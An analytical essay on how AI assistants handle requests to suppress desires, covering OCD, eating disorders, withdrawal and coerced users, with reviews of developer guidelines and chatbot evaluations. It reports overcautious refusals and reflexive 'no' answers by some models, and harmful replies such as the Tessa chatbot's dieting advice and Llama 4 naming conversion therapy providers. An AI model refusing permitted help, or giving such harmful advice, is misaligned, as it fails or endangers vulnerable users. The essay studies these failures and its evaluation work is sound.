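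These results are encouraging, but the test couldn't show whether the models would mistake a gay man who was ashamed for someone with OCD. The seven comparison cases described people with conditions such as depression and panic disorder, and none described such a man. The descriptions were also tidy summaries, unlike what people write to an assistant. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), models working alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9 percent of medical scenarios, yet members of the public who consulted them did no better than people who used other sources.

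Unlike a physician reading a written case, an assistant can see the conversation develop. The man with OCD tends to rephrase the same question, ask for a percentage or a guarantee, and report testing himself, such as by looking at pictures of men to see what he feels. He usually describes dread of what the thought might mean, while the ashamed gay man is more likely to describe people he has wanted. Neither sign is reliable, since a gay man can be terrified and can also have OCD.

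When the pattern is clear, the assistant should answer the factual question once, accurately, and then stop answering it:

> You've asked me this in several ways tonight, and each answer seems to have helped for only a few minutes. That can happen with OCD, though I can't diagnose it. I don't think another answer from me would help, so I'm going to leave the question open. The doubt may feel unbearable for a while and then ease. A therapist trained in exposure and response prevention can help you practise this. If you feel you might hurt yourself, I want to know, and we'll deal with that straight away. What were you going to do this evening before the doubt started?

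The last two sentences matter because a cold refusal could be dangerous. One of Barkhuff's posters turned to AI because they feared they would harm themselves without some reassurance. Zaboski and colleagues also warn that an environment where questions are never answered isn't ideal.

Suggesting that a man talk to someone from his faith suits the occasional pornography viewer, but it needs more care when his guilt looks like scrupulosity. *From Doubt to Direction*, a paper on scrupulosity in young people, notes that religious communities can unintentionally reinforce the rituals or supply the reassurance. Confession is an obvious example. Kim and colleagues cite a survey of 110 clergy in Guam, who recognized religious obsessions as OCD in 22 percent of cases and obsessions about sexual orientation in 7 percent. A priest who has worked with a therapist could be a great help, but an assistant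 shouldn't suggest more confession to a man who already confesses four times a week.

### Eating disorders

A user who asks for help to "stop eating at night" might be eating out of boredom, or because she has had nothing since breakfast. People with anorexia restrict their food until they are dangerously thin. People with bulimia binge and then vomit, fast or exercise to compensate, while people with binge-eating disorder binge without compensating. The British psychiatrist Christopher Fairburn attributed the cycle in bulimia to strict rules about food. The person gets hungry, breaks a rule, decides the day is ruined and binges, then makes stricter rules. If the user has been restricting her food, an assistant that suggests waiting twenty minutes for the urge to pass would be helping her ignore hunger.

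The best-known evidence that hunger itself changes people is a 1940s Minnesota study in which Ancel Keys and his colleagues half-starved 36 healthy male volunteers for six months. The men became preoccupied with food, and some binged when they could eat freely again. But not every diet leads to an eating disorder. In 2003, Katherine Presnell and Eric Stice assigned young women to a six-week low-calorie diet or a waiting list, and the dieters ended up with fewer bulimic symptoms. Restraint is therefore mainly a danger to people who are already ill or close to it, and an assistant often can't tell who they are.

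The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, had no such excuse when it ran a chatbot called Tessa, because the chatbot's users came to it about eating disorders. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), researchers had designed Tessa with NEDA funding to help prevent eating disorders. At first it could give only replies they had written in advance, but Cass, the company that operated it, added a generative question-and-answer feature in 2022.

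In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder since childhood, asked NEDA's chatbot, Tessa, how it supported people with eating disorders. It suggested "healthy eating habits". When she asked for more, it said she could lose one to two pounds a week by eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and running a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. A doctor might give the same advice to an overweight patient without an eating disorder. Maxwell posted about the exchange and sent NEDA screenshots. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than a day after she sent them.

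NEDA had meanwhile announced that it would close its helpline, which had run for more than twenty years. CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice* reports that the decision came after the helpline's staff voted to unionize. People who relied on the helpline therefore faced losing both it and the chatbot. NEDA and Cass both apologized. NEDA said that Cass had changed Tessa without its knowledge, and Cass replied that the change was part of their contract.

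Generative AI was probably not solely to blame. In October 2022 another specialist, Monika Ostroff, had sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa told her to choose fruit over an "unhealthy" snack like a bag of chips. Cass's founder said this reply came from the prewritten script, though the psychologist who led the design team denied writing it. The original Tessa had done reasonably well in a randomized trial, but that result did not guarantee that it would be safe after someone changed it.

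General assistants have made similar mistakes with children. *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas* (Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT 3.5 and an early version of Claude in the winter of 2023–24, using scripts for ten invented users aged 10 to 15. Two were underweight and wanted to lose weight quickly without their parents knowing. The chatbots discouraged drastic measures and suggested talking to adults, but across the conversations they also gave tips that encouraged restriction, such as drinking water to prevent snacking. They didn't ask for more information before giving advice. Both models are long out of date, and a recent review, *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, cites evidence that later ones can respond to symptoms with empathy and suitable guidance.

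Whether newer models give safe advice still depends on recognizing the condition. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, tested 41 models on 19 invented cases. When a patient with binge-eating disorder asked about medication, 79 percent of replies recommended lisdexamfetamine, a stimulant that US regulators have approved for that disorder. The models rated the same drug as a bad choice for anorexia and bulimia, where it carries significant risks, so they could distinguish these disorders when the case was clear. But loss of control over eating occurs in more than one of them, and the study didn't test whether the models could tell them apart when the message was vague.

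The physical warning signs of an eating disorder are low weight, fainting, missed periods, vomiting and laxative use. Other signs are secrecy, exercising to make up for eating, and food rules that keep getting stricter. An assistant that sees these signs should stop helping with calorie limits, weight targets, fasting and resisting hunger. It can still help the person plan regular meals, which is where Fairburn's treatment begins. The person should see a doctor even if they feel well, and urgently if they have fainted or have chest pain.

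### Stopping alcohol or sedatives suddenly

Alcohol strengthens the brain's main calming signals and weakens its main excitatory ones. Benzodiazepines such as diazepam only strengthen the calming signals. After months of heavy use, the brain has adapted by becoming more excitable, and it stays that way if the person suddenly stops. Mild withdrawal causes shaking, sweating and anxiety. Some people have seizures, usually within two days of the last drink, and a small minority develop *delirium tremens* a day or two later, with confusion, hallucinations, fever and a racing heart. Delirium tremens can be fatal, especially without treatment. Withdrawal from a long-acting sedative can start days after the last tablet, when the person thinks the worst is over.

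Ordinary self-control help is dangerous for someone who is physically dependent on alcohol. Removing triggers would mean pouring away every bottle in the house, and if a man who drinks a bottle of vodka a day did that, he could have a withdrawal seizure the next night. Shame makes this more likely. If his religion forbids alcohol, he may want to stop all at once and may not want a doctor to know.

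The most alarming test of chatbots on this subject is in *Evaluating generative AI responses to real-world drug-related questions* (Giorgi, Isman and colleagues, 2024). It used a Reddit post from someone who took several grams of heroin a day, planned to quit abruptly and asked whether it was safe to detox at home. The researchers had GPT-4 reword the background 100 times and answer yes or no each time. It answered yes 23 times. Heroin withdrawal is less likely to cause fatal seizures than alcohol withdrawal, but a person who relapses after losing tolerance can easily overdose. The team used a 2023 model, a setting that made its answers more random, and a prompt saying that nobody was at risk. A typical user would have got a longer and probably more cautious answer. Only one clinician flagged the danger in the original reply, which is also worrying.

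Newer models seem less likely to give advice that is plainly wrong, but they may leave out safety warnings. Petrova (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools answer addiction questions accurately but lack medical nuance*, describes a study in which researchers asked the fifth version of ChatGPT 14 common questions about addiction. Reviewers rated none of the answers unsatisfactory, but the answer about managing withdrawal didn't mention that withdrawal from alcohol or benzodiazepines can be fatal. The researchers didn't ask whether home detox was safe, so it's unclear how often a current model would still say yes. Uscher-Pines, Sousa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Generative AI Chatbots for Alcohol Misuse Support*, found that each of seven chatbots gave at least one piece of inappropriate, overstated or inaccurate guidance.

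An assistant can also lose time by asking too many questions. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) lists a case in which a patient was having more seizures after abruptly stopping diazepam, and the AI kept asking for information when it should have acted. The paper's preferred answer was to restart diazepam immediately on a structured taper, but a member of the public having seizures needs an ambulance first.

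Before suggesting that anyone stop drinking or taking sedatives, the assistant should ask how much they take each day and what happened the last time they went without. If the person shakes in the morning, drinks to steady their hands, has had a seizure before, or has taken sedatives daily for weeks, the assistant should tell them plainly not to stop suddenly and to see a doctor about cutting down safely. Many people can cut down at home, because the danger comes from stopping without supervision. Anyone who becomes confused, hallucinates or has a seizure needs an ambulance.

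### When somebody else wants the desire gone

A fifteen-year-old boy asks how to stop looking at men, because his father has threatened to throw him out. A woman asks how to stop wanting to see her friends, because her husband says it is disloyal. Helping them with self-control would serve the father and the husband. If it worked, the woman would have fewer people to turn to, and she might conclude that her wish for company was the problem.

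Pressure alone doesn't make a request suspect, since the gambler's wife is right to press him. But if nobody punished the boy or the woman, their desires would apparently do them very little harm.

A parent may also be standing behind the boy when he makes such a request, or may read the conversation later. Signs include "he wants to see what you say", a request for a plan to show somebody, a deadline set by another person, or a sudden change from a teenager's spelling to an adult's vocabulary. The reply has to be safe for the boy even if a parent reads it. The assistant shouldn't state that he is gay, urge him to come out or accuse his father of abuse. It can say that it won't provide exercises to change attractions, because they rarely work and can hurt people. It can also ask whether he is safe and free to talk, in a form that he can answer with one word. If he is free to talk, the assistant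 can help him think about where he could sleep if things got worse, and which adult he trusts. Advising him to delete the conversation isn't always safe, because a missing history can make a controlling person suspicious.

An assistant also shouldn't tell every young user to talk to their parents. That advice is usually right for an underweight girl who is hiding how little she eats, since her wish for secrecy is part of the danger. But the boy may lose his home if his parents find out what he is hiding.

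### How much evidence should change the reply

An assistant that looked for these conditions everywhere would also do harm. The more harm a false alarm would do, the less readily the assistant should depart from its default response.

| Possible situation | Evidence that should be enough | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on alcohol or sedatives | One sign | A medical appointment, and perhaps a few more days of drinking |
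| Eating disorder | One physical sign, or secrecy together with strict food rules | Someone who could safely diet gets no calorie target |
| OCD about orientation or sin | A pattern over several messages | An ashamed gay man hears that his attraction may be a symptom |
| Pressure or monitoring | One sign | A guarded reply that an adult may find condescending |

Withdrawal is the easiest case in which to decide whether to warn the user. If missing a dangerous dependence is fifty times as bad as giving a needless warning, the warning is worth giving whenever the probability of such a dependence is above about 2 percent. The figure of fifty is only illustrative, but the threshold would be low for any plausible figure.

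OCD is much harder to recognize. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 people who ask how to stop thinking they are gay have OCD, and that 80 percent of those 10 repeat the question in a conversation, compared with 30 percent of the other 90. Then 8 people with OCD repeat the question and so do 27 without it, so a person who repeats it has about a 23 percent chance of having OCD. Repetition alone is therefore weak evidence. An ashamed man may ask three times because he can't believe anyone would be kind to him. If the assistant suggests OCD, he may take that as proof that he is really straight and spend years treating an illness he doesn't have.

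Families can also seize on the diagnosis. Aboujaoude and Starcevic (2021), in *Case Report*, describe a patient whose doubts about gender looked to others like OCD, and whose parent seemed to prefer that explanation to the possibility that the patient was transgender. An assistant can reduce this risk by changing its own behavior before naming a condition. For example, when a user asks the same question a fifth time, it can decline to answer without mentioning OCD.

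Some evidence suggests that current models don't treat every problem as an illness. Flathers and colleagues included a person under ordinary stress among their cases. When that person asked an open question, the models recommended an average of 1.6 interventions, compared with 11.8 across all the cases. But 95 percent of replies to patients and their relatives recommended seeing a professional. A woman who has read that advice in every answer about sleep and homework may well skip it when the assistant is telling her not to stop her diazepam tonight. The assistant has to put the warning first and explain that stopping suddenly could cause a seizure.

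## What developers instruct and how assistants respond in tests

Some developers publish the instructions they use to shape their models' behaviour, and these cover parts of what the gay man and the gambler ask for. Outside researchers and campaigners have also tested how assistants reply to people in similar positions.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave and includes sample replies marked as compliant or as violations. In the October 27, 2025 edition, OpenAI tells the model to acknowledge a distressed user's feelings without judgement, stigma or dismissiveness. The model should not offer unrealistic reassurance, normalize harmful behaviour, give diagnoses or recommend specific treatments, and it should never change the subject or quit the conversation.

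OpenAI has revised the document at least twice since then, in December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention new guidance on teenagers and on false or unsupported premises, but no change to the general advice on mental health. The guidance on premises could matter when a user asks "how do I cure this?", because the premise of the question is that the user has an illness. OpenAI also says that the document is partly a target and that its models don't yet follow it perfectly.

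### How far OpenAI's rules settle the two cases

As written, the rules exclude all three ways of failing the gambler. They require the model never to quit the conversation, which rules out a flat refusal, and to avoid normalizing harm, which rules out telling him that his betting is fine. OpenAI also marks a bare referral as a violation, in an example where the assistant tells a suicidal user only that it isn't a therapist and gives a crisis line.

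The rules are less clear about what he should get instead. OpenAI wants the model to help people feel heard, explore what they are going through and find resources, rather than focus on "fixing" the problem. That is good advice for someone who is grieving, but the gambler lost his wages an hour ago and can fix part of his problem before bed by turning on the gambling block in his banking app. A model that applied the advice strictly might respond kindly and name a gambling charity without ever mentioning the block.

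The gambler may also change his mind during the night. OpenAI tells the model to point out briefly when a request seems to conflict with the user's long-term goals, and then to respect the user's decision. In one example, a user furious about a missed promotion asks for a resignation letter. A compliant assistant pauses first, because the user has previously said that saving for a home is a priority. By the same reasoning, an assistant should remind the gambler of his losses if he comes back at midnight asking for betting tips. But if he insists, the guideline favours his new request over his earlier request to be stopped.

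The guidance is less clear about the gay man's case. The ban on stigma and diagnosis means the model shouldn't call his attraction an illness, but it doesn't settle whether the model should give him exercises for suppressing it. OpenAI doesn't want the model to steer users towards an agenda of its own, and on most moral questions it wants the model to set out different views without taking a side. The model may explain that no evidence supports a practice, but it shouldn't issue a blanket condemnation or try to persuade the user.

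The document could support two very different replies. One assistant might explain that attempts to change rarely work and, if the man says he understands and wants to try anyway, write him a plan. Another might give the same explanation but decline to write the plan because it would probably hurt him.

One of OpenAI's examples is closer to the gay man's situation. A user asks whether it is okay to enjoy reading hardcore erotica with his wife. OpenAI treats a plain yes as compliant and rejects a reply that urges the user to consider how such interests fit his values. A model that learned from this example would probably reassure the gay man if he asked whether his attraction was okay, but he has asked how to end it.

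The document also ranks its instructions by authority. The mental health advice is a default that users and companies building on OpenAI's models can explicitly override. A religious counselling app might therefore tell the model to treat same-sex attraction as something to overcome, though OpenAI's separate usage policies or a higher-ranked rule might prevent this. One higher-ranked rule requires the model to apply the same standards to people in similar situations. This would stop an assistant from treating attraction to men as a special kind of problem, but it wouldn't stop one from helping a gay man suppress his attraction to men if it were equally willing to help a straight man suppress his attraction to women.

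When the model is unsure what a user means, OpenAI advises it to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, which resembles the reasoning behind the loss table. OpenAI says the model should usually attempt an answer and ask its question in the same message, which was also the better order in the worked example.

But in a passage on factual uncertainty, OpenAI ranks possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This order makes sense for a question about the population of Paraguay. A model that applied it to the gambler might give no advice rather than advice that could prove unnecessary, even though saying nothing is one of the two mistakes and the advice would burden him very little.

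OpenAI's examples can also go wrong. In one, a user says they hate how fat they are and asks how to starve themselves without other people noticing. In the compliant reply, the assistant sympathizes, explains that starving and hiding it isn't healthy, and offers "alternative ways to get to what you want". If the user wants to be thinner, the assistant's next message could easily be a diet plan, which is the mistake Tessa made.

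The December 2025 revision adds protections for teenagers. The model should refuse to help them conceal harm, and when there is a credible risk, it should encourage them to involve parents, guardians, other trusted adults or professionals. For the fifteen-year-old whose father has threatened to throw him out, the model would have to suggest someone on that list other than a parent.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

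Anthropic relies less on sample replies and more on explaining its reasons. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and the company uses it in training. The document treats an unhelpful answer as a real downside and never as automatically safe. By that standard, Anthropic can't excuse a mistaken refusal to help the gambler by saying that the assistant at least did nothing wrong.

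The constitution also asks Claude to respect people's right to make their own decisions and to care about their long-term wellbeing. Both considerations favour helping the gambler who asks for help to stop. They conflict in the gay man's case, because respect for his autonomy is a reason to give him the exercises he requests and concern for his wellbeing is a reason not to.

Anthropic's guidance for such conflicts is that Claude should generally lean towards a person's autonomy when a legal activity endangers only the person who wants to do it. On that basis, the man could reasonably expect Claude to provide his exercises. But Anthropic also warns against serving short-term impulses at the expense of long-term interests, and asks whether a person would endorse a form of reliance on reflection. The man's wish to be straight isn't a short-term impulse, and he may endorse it every time he reflects,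 which is also why his case was difficult for Frankfurt's theory.

Another part of the constitution is more useful here. Claude should imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the reply that would work best across the whole group. The people who write "help me stop being attracted to men" include ashamed adults, frightened teenagers, straight men with OCD and a few who have chosen celibacy after long thought. Suppression exercises would probably help almost none of them, because the attraction seldom changes and suppression doesn't seem to work in OCD. This method gives a firmer answer than weighing autonomy against wellbeing, but only if the model already has the evidence about suppression. A model with the false information that the exercises work could consider the same people and provide the exercises.

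For the vaguer message, "help me stop wanting this, I hate it," the exercise leads towards the default response. The result still depends on how many senders have a compulsion and how bad each mistake would be, and Anthropic leaves the model to guess both.

### GLAAD's test of Llama 4

The best-known test of whether an assistant will mistakenly help suppress a desire comes from GLAAD, an American LGBTQ advocacy organization. In April 2025, it asked Llama 4, which Meta had released that month, for help with "unwanted same-sex attraction". People who promote conversion therapy use that phrase, but so do people struggling with their sexuality, as GLAAD explained in Tech Policy Press' *GLAAD maps where AI fails LGBTQ people and how to fix it*.

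Llama 4's first reply described conversion therapy as harmful, pointed to the Trevor Project and GLAAD, and said that it was okay to be LGBT. In response to the second and third prompts, however, the model wrote that "some individuals explore: Conversion therapy" and suggested providers, according to Hotspots Magazine's *Meta's new AI sparks outrage over conversion therapy suggestion* (2025). Gay Express' *Meta Under Fire After AI Recommends ‘Conversion Therapy’* reports that the model added a caveat that many professionals criticize the approach because of potential harm.

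The wording is milder than a recommendation, but it could do similar damage, because a man who is already ashamed could easily remember the provider's name and forget the caveat. The user had mentioned an unwanted attraction, and the model brought up the treatment, much as some therapists had done with clients who never asked to change.

Meta may have made such replies more likely by trying to make the model balanced. When it announced Llama 4, the company said it wanted to remove bias and make sure the model could understand and articulate both sides of an issue. GLAAD objected, in a statement reprinted by The Advocate, that this kind of "both-sidesism" puts junk science on the same level as established research. GLAAD is right about whether change efforts work, because the evidence is strongly against them. The objection would be weaker if the user had asked whether a religious man should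 marry, live alone or look for a boyfriend. Nobody has shown that training for balance caused the replies, and a model without that training might also produce them if its training data included many web pages containing the phrase.

The test is weak evidence of how often this happens. GLAAD campaigns against conversion therapy, and it published screenshots without giving a sample size. If the second and third prompts were follow-up questions, the model gave in as the user persisted. If they were separate attempts, its replies varied by chance. In either case, a tester who looked only at the first reply would have passed the model.

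The Llama 4 replies are also old evidence, though GLAAD was still citing them in a report it previewed in June 2026, according to Axios' *GLAAD warns AI could deepen anti-LGBTQ bias* (2026). They show that a major company's model could make this mistake in 2025, but not whether the models people use now still make it.

### Questions about drinking

Researchers have studied mistaken refusal more systematically, though usually as part of a broader test of quality. Uscher-Pines and colleagues invented one person with a drinking problem and simulated a week of conversations with each of seven publicly available chatbots, some of them general assistants and others behavioural health products. The 25 prompts came from real Reddit posts. Four clinicians scored every transcript for the chatbot's empathy, quality of information, usefulness, responsiveness and awareness of its own limits.

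The chatbots averaged 4.6 out of 5 for empathy but only 2.7 for the quality of their information. None used stigmatizing or judgemental language, and all encouraged the user to believe that he could change. Their overall scores varied widely, from 2.1 to 4.5. Products built for behavioural health did no better than general ones.

A warm but poorly informed chatbot is more likely to fail the gambler by reassuring him than by refusing to help. Flat refusal doesn't seem to have been the main problem, although the study wasn't designed to count refusals. The clinicians also assessed whether each chatbot ever challenged the user or only validated his feelings, which is close to a measure of false reassurance. Developers could usefully report that measure separately, because a high empathy score can hide false reassurance.

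The design has some advantages over a set of single questions, since a real user may well come back every night for a week. But the study tested all seven chatbots with the same fictional drinker. The published summary doesn't name the chatbots or their versions, so readers can't tell from it which models did well or whether they are still in use.

### Questions from people who use drugs

*HRIPBench* (Wang, Diao and colleagues, 2025) tests how models respond to people who use drugs, whom assistants might be especially inclined to turn away. It has 2,160 questions that such people might ask. In 1,638 of them, the user asks whether something is safe, such as driving after taking a particular drug. Another 372 ask for a number, such as how long an effect lasts, and 150 ask about mixing two drugs. The researchers put the questions to eleven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, o4-mini,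 Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and two medical models.

With ordinary instructions, ten of the eleven models gave a usable reply to more than 95 percent of the questions, and GPT-4.1 replied to all of them. Most failures to answer weren't refusals. Gemma 3 answered only a third of the questions about numbers because it usually returned an empty reply. OpenBio, one of the medical models, answered none of the questions about mixing drugs when given reference material, because it wrote only a placeholder for a source. A low response rate can therefore reflect formatting problems as much as excessive caution.

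Caution is clearer in the answers themselves. OpenBio replied to every safety question, but it answered most of them with "no" and recognized only 15 percent of the activities that the reference sources considered safe. It would get a perfect score on a test that counted only refusals, even though a "no" would have the effect of a refusal for someone seeking advice.

Better models had a smaller version of the same bias. GPT-4.1 wrongly answered no to 22 percent of the questions whose correct answer was yes, while 96 percent of its yes answers were correct. Giving it relevant passages from the reference sources cut the rate of wrong no answers to about 12 percent without making its yes answers less reliable. On these questions, the added passages therefore reduced unnecessary warnings without producing more dangerous permissions.

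The models could also understate danger. o4-mini rated combining opioids and ketamine as low risk under careful medical supervision, which someone taking them alone doesn't have. The reference source called the combination dangerous because an unconscious person can choke on vomit.

Unlike the gambler, most of the people asking these questions want to use a drug more safely and haven't said they want to stop. Wang and colleagues also made the models reply in a fixed format beginning with yes or no, which few real users would ask for. A language model wrote most of the questions from reference texts. The results are therefore better evidence of what information models can provide than of how they would answer a frightened person.

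### Questions about suicide

In 2025 Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, tested refusal more directly. They wrote 30 questions about suicide, and 13 clinicians rated how risky it would be to answer each one. The team then asked each of three chatbots (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) every question 100 times, collecting 9,000 replies. Developers have since replaced these models.

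None of the chatbots directly answered the questions that clinicians considered most dangerous. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest ones, such as requests for statistics, while Gemini was more reluctant even when the risk was low. Answers to questions between these extremes were inconsistent. ChatGPT usually declined to directly answer requests for the best online resources for a person with suicidal thoughts, though it often answered questions that the clinicians thought riskier.

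That refusal resembles how an assistant would treat the gambler if it reacted to the word "gambling" instead of his request. The person asking the question wanted help, but the question contained an alarming word. Still, counting direct answers is a crude way to score such replies, because a chatbot that gives a crisis line and asks whether the user is safe hasn't answered directly but may have done what a clinician would do first.

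Unlike most of the other tests, RAND's used questions that ranged from safe to dangerous, so a model could fail by answering too little as well as too much. A model that refused everything would have done badly on half of the test.

### Stigma towards people and stigma in words

An assistant can answer a request and still make the person feel worse about asking. In 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere gave language models short descriptions of people with different conditions, then asked survey questions used to measure stigma, such as how willing one would be to work closely with the person. The models' answers showed more stigma towards people with alcohol dependence or schizophrenia than towards those with depression. Newer and larger models did no better than older ones.

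No chatbot in the alcohol study used judgemental language. The Stanford results may have been different because the Stanford team asked models to judge a third person, while the alcohol study looked at replies to the drinker himself. A model may have learned to be polite to the person it is talking to but still judge people like him harshly when someone else asks about them. Neither study tested this, but if it is true, a model would answer the gambler kindly and might answer his wife more harshly when she asked whether she could ever trust him again.

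Developers can fairly easily get assistants to use fewer stigmatizing words. Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, describes a study in which carefully written instructions made models' answers about alcohol and drugs less stigmatizing. Its list of recommended terms replaces "addict" with "person with substance use disorder", and "habit" and "alcoholism" with "alcohol use disorder".

These changes are sensible for someone who has the disorder, but they could backfire with someone who doesn't. Someone who occasionally watches pornography has a habit, and an assistant that avoided the word "habit" as trivializing and called it a disorder would give him the diagnosis he fears. A vocabulary rule can make an assistant sound more respectful but also more likely to encourage mistaken suppression, because the respectful terms are often names of illnesses.

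### A test that counts both mistakes

GLAAD tested for one of the two mistakes, and the tests on alcohol, drugs and suicide mostly tested for the other or for general quality. A developer that used only one kind of test could improve its assistant's score by having it make the other mistake more often. Suppose half of a test's invented users have a compulsion and half have a harmless desire. The table uses invented error rates and the costs from the worked example, 6 for mistaken suppression and 4 for mistaken refusal.

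| What the model does | Mistaken suppression among users with a harmless desire | Mistaken refusal among users with a compulsion | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone a plan for beating an addiction | 100% | 0% | 3.0 |
| Refuses everyone | 0% | 100% | 2.0 |
| Usually tells the two apart | 15% | 20% | 0.85 |

The first model would rank highest on a test for refusals, and the second model would rank highest on a test like GLAAD's. The third would rank highest only on a test that covers both groups.

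Such a test could use matched messages. Each might start with "I was on it until three again last night, and I hate that I keep wanting it," where "it" is a dating app for meeting men, a dating app for meeting women, pornography or a betting site. The user might then add that his family would be disgusted, that he has missed the rent twice and had a warning at work, both of these things, or neither. That makes 16 versions. If the assistant offers a spending limit to the man on the app for meeting women and tells the man on the app for meeting men to examine his urges, the difference must come from the desire, because everything else is the same.

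Attraction itself needs a separate set, since there may be no behaviour to match. The natural comparison is between a man who wants to stop being attracted to men and one who wants to stop being attracted to women. OCD and alcohol dependence would each need a separate set too, with its own standards for a good reply.

When a message mentions neither shame nor losses, readers can't tell from the words alone which mistake a reply makes. Researchers should therefore give each invented user a history and reveal it over about five turns. In the second turn, the user might push back with "I know all that, just tell me how to get rid of it." In the fourth, he might reveal that he has borrowed money from his mother, or that he spends twenty minutes a week on the app. The first reply shows how the assistant handles uncertainty, and the last shows whether it changes course. Llama 4's replies are a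 good reason to continue the test past the first answer.

A scripted user turn may not fit what the assistant has just written. Another language model could play the user and respond more naturally, but it might depart from the history or become unrealistically agreeable. A researcher could use scripts for the main comparison and a simulated user for a smaller check.

Choosing who judges the replies is harder. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that, after work with more than 170 mental health experts, 65 to 80 percent fewer replies fell short of the company's standards. Yet according to Platformer, the clinicians on its panel disagreed about whether a reply was desirable up to 29 percent of the time. That work concerned crises such as psychosis and suicidal thoughts, and clinicians might disagree even more about how an assistant should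 reply to a religious man who wants to be straight.

At least three people should therefore rate each conversation without knowing which model produced it. Some should be clinicians, and others should have direct experience, such as having stopped gambling or having tried to change their sexual orientation. The second group should include a few people who valued trying to change their orientation, so that it doesn't represent only one side, as some studies' samples have. If clinicians and former participants give different ratings, the researcher should publish both, because an average would hide their disagreement about how bad mistaken suppression is, one of the things developers most need to know.

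The raters should also judge how useful each reply was, because a model that gave everyone the default response would make neither mistake. In the worked example, that response still scores 1, slightly worse than the 0.85 for the third model in the table, because people with an obvious compulsion get a milder answer than they need.

The test would need roughly 200 conversations in each group to distinguish a model that makes a mistake in 10 percent of conversations from one that makes it in 20 percent. Twenty-five starting messages in 16 versions would give 400 conversations, half of them with signs of real losses. Somewhat more would be better, since versions of the same message resemble one another. The researcher should run them in the public app as well as in the developers' interface, record the date and model version, and keep some of the messages secret so that companies can't train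 on them. If three raters each spent five minutes on every conversation, reading 400 conversations would take 100 hours in total per model.
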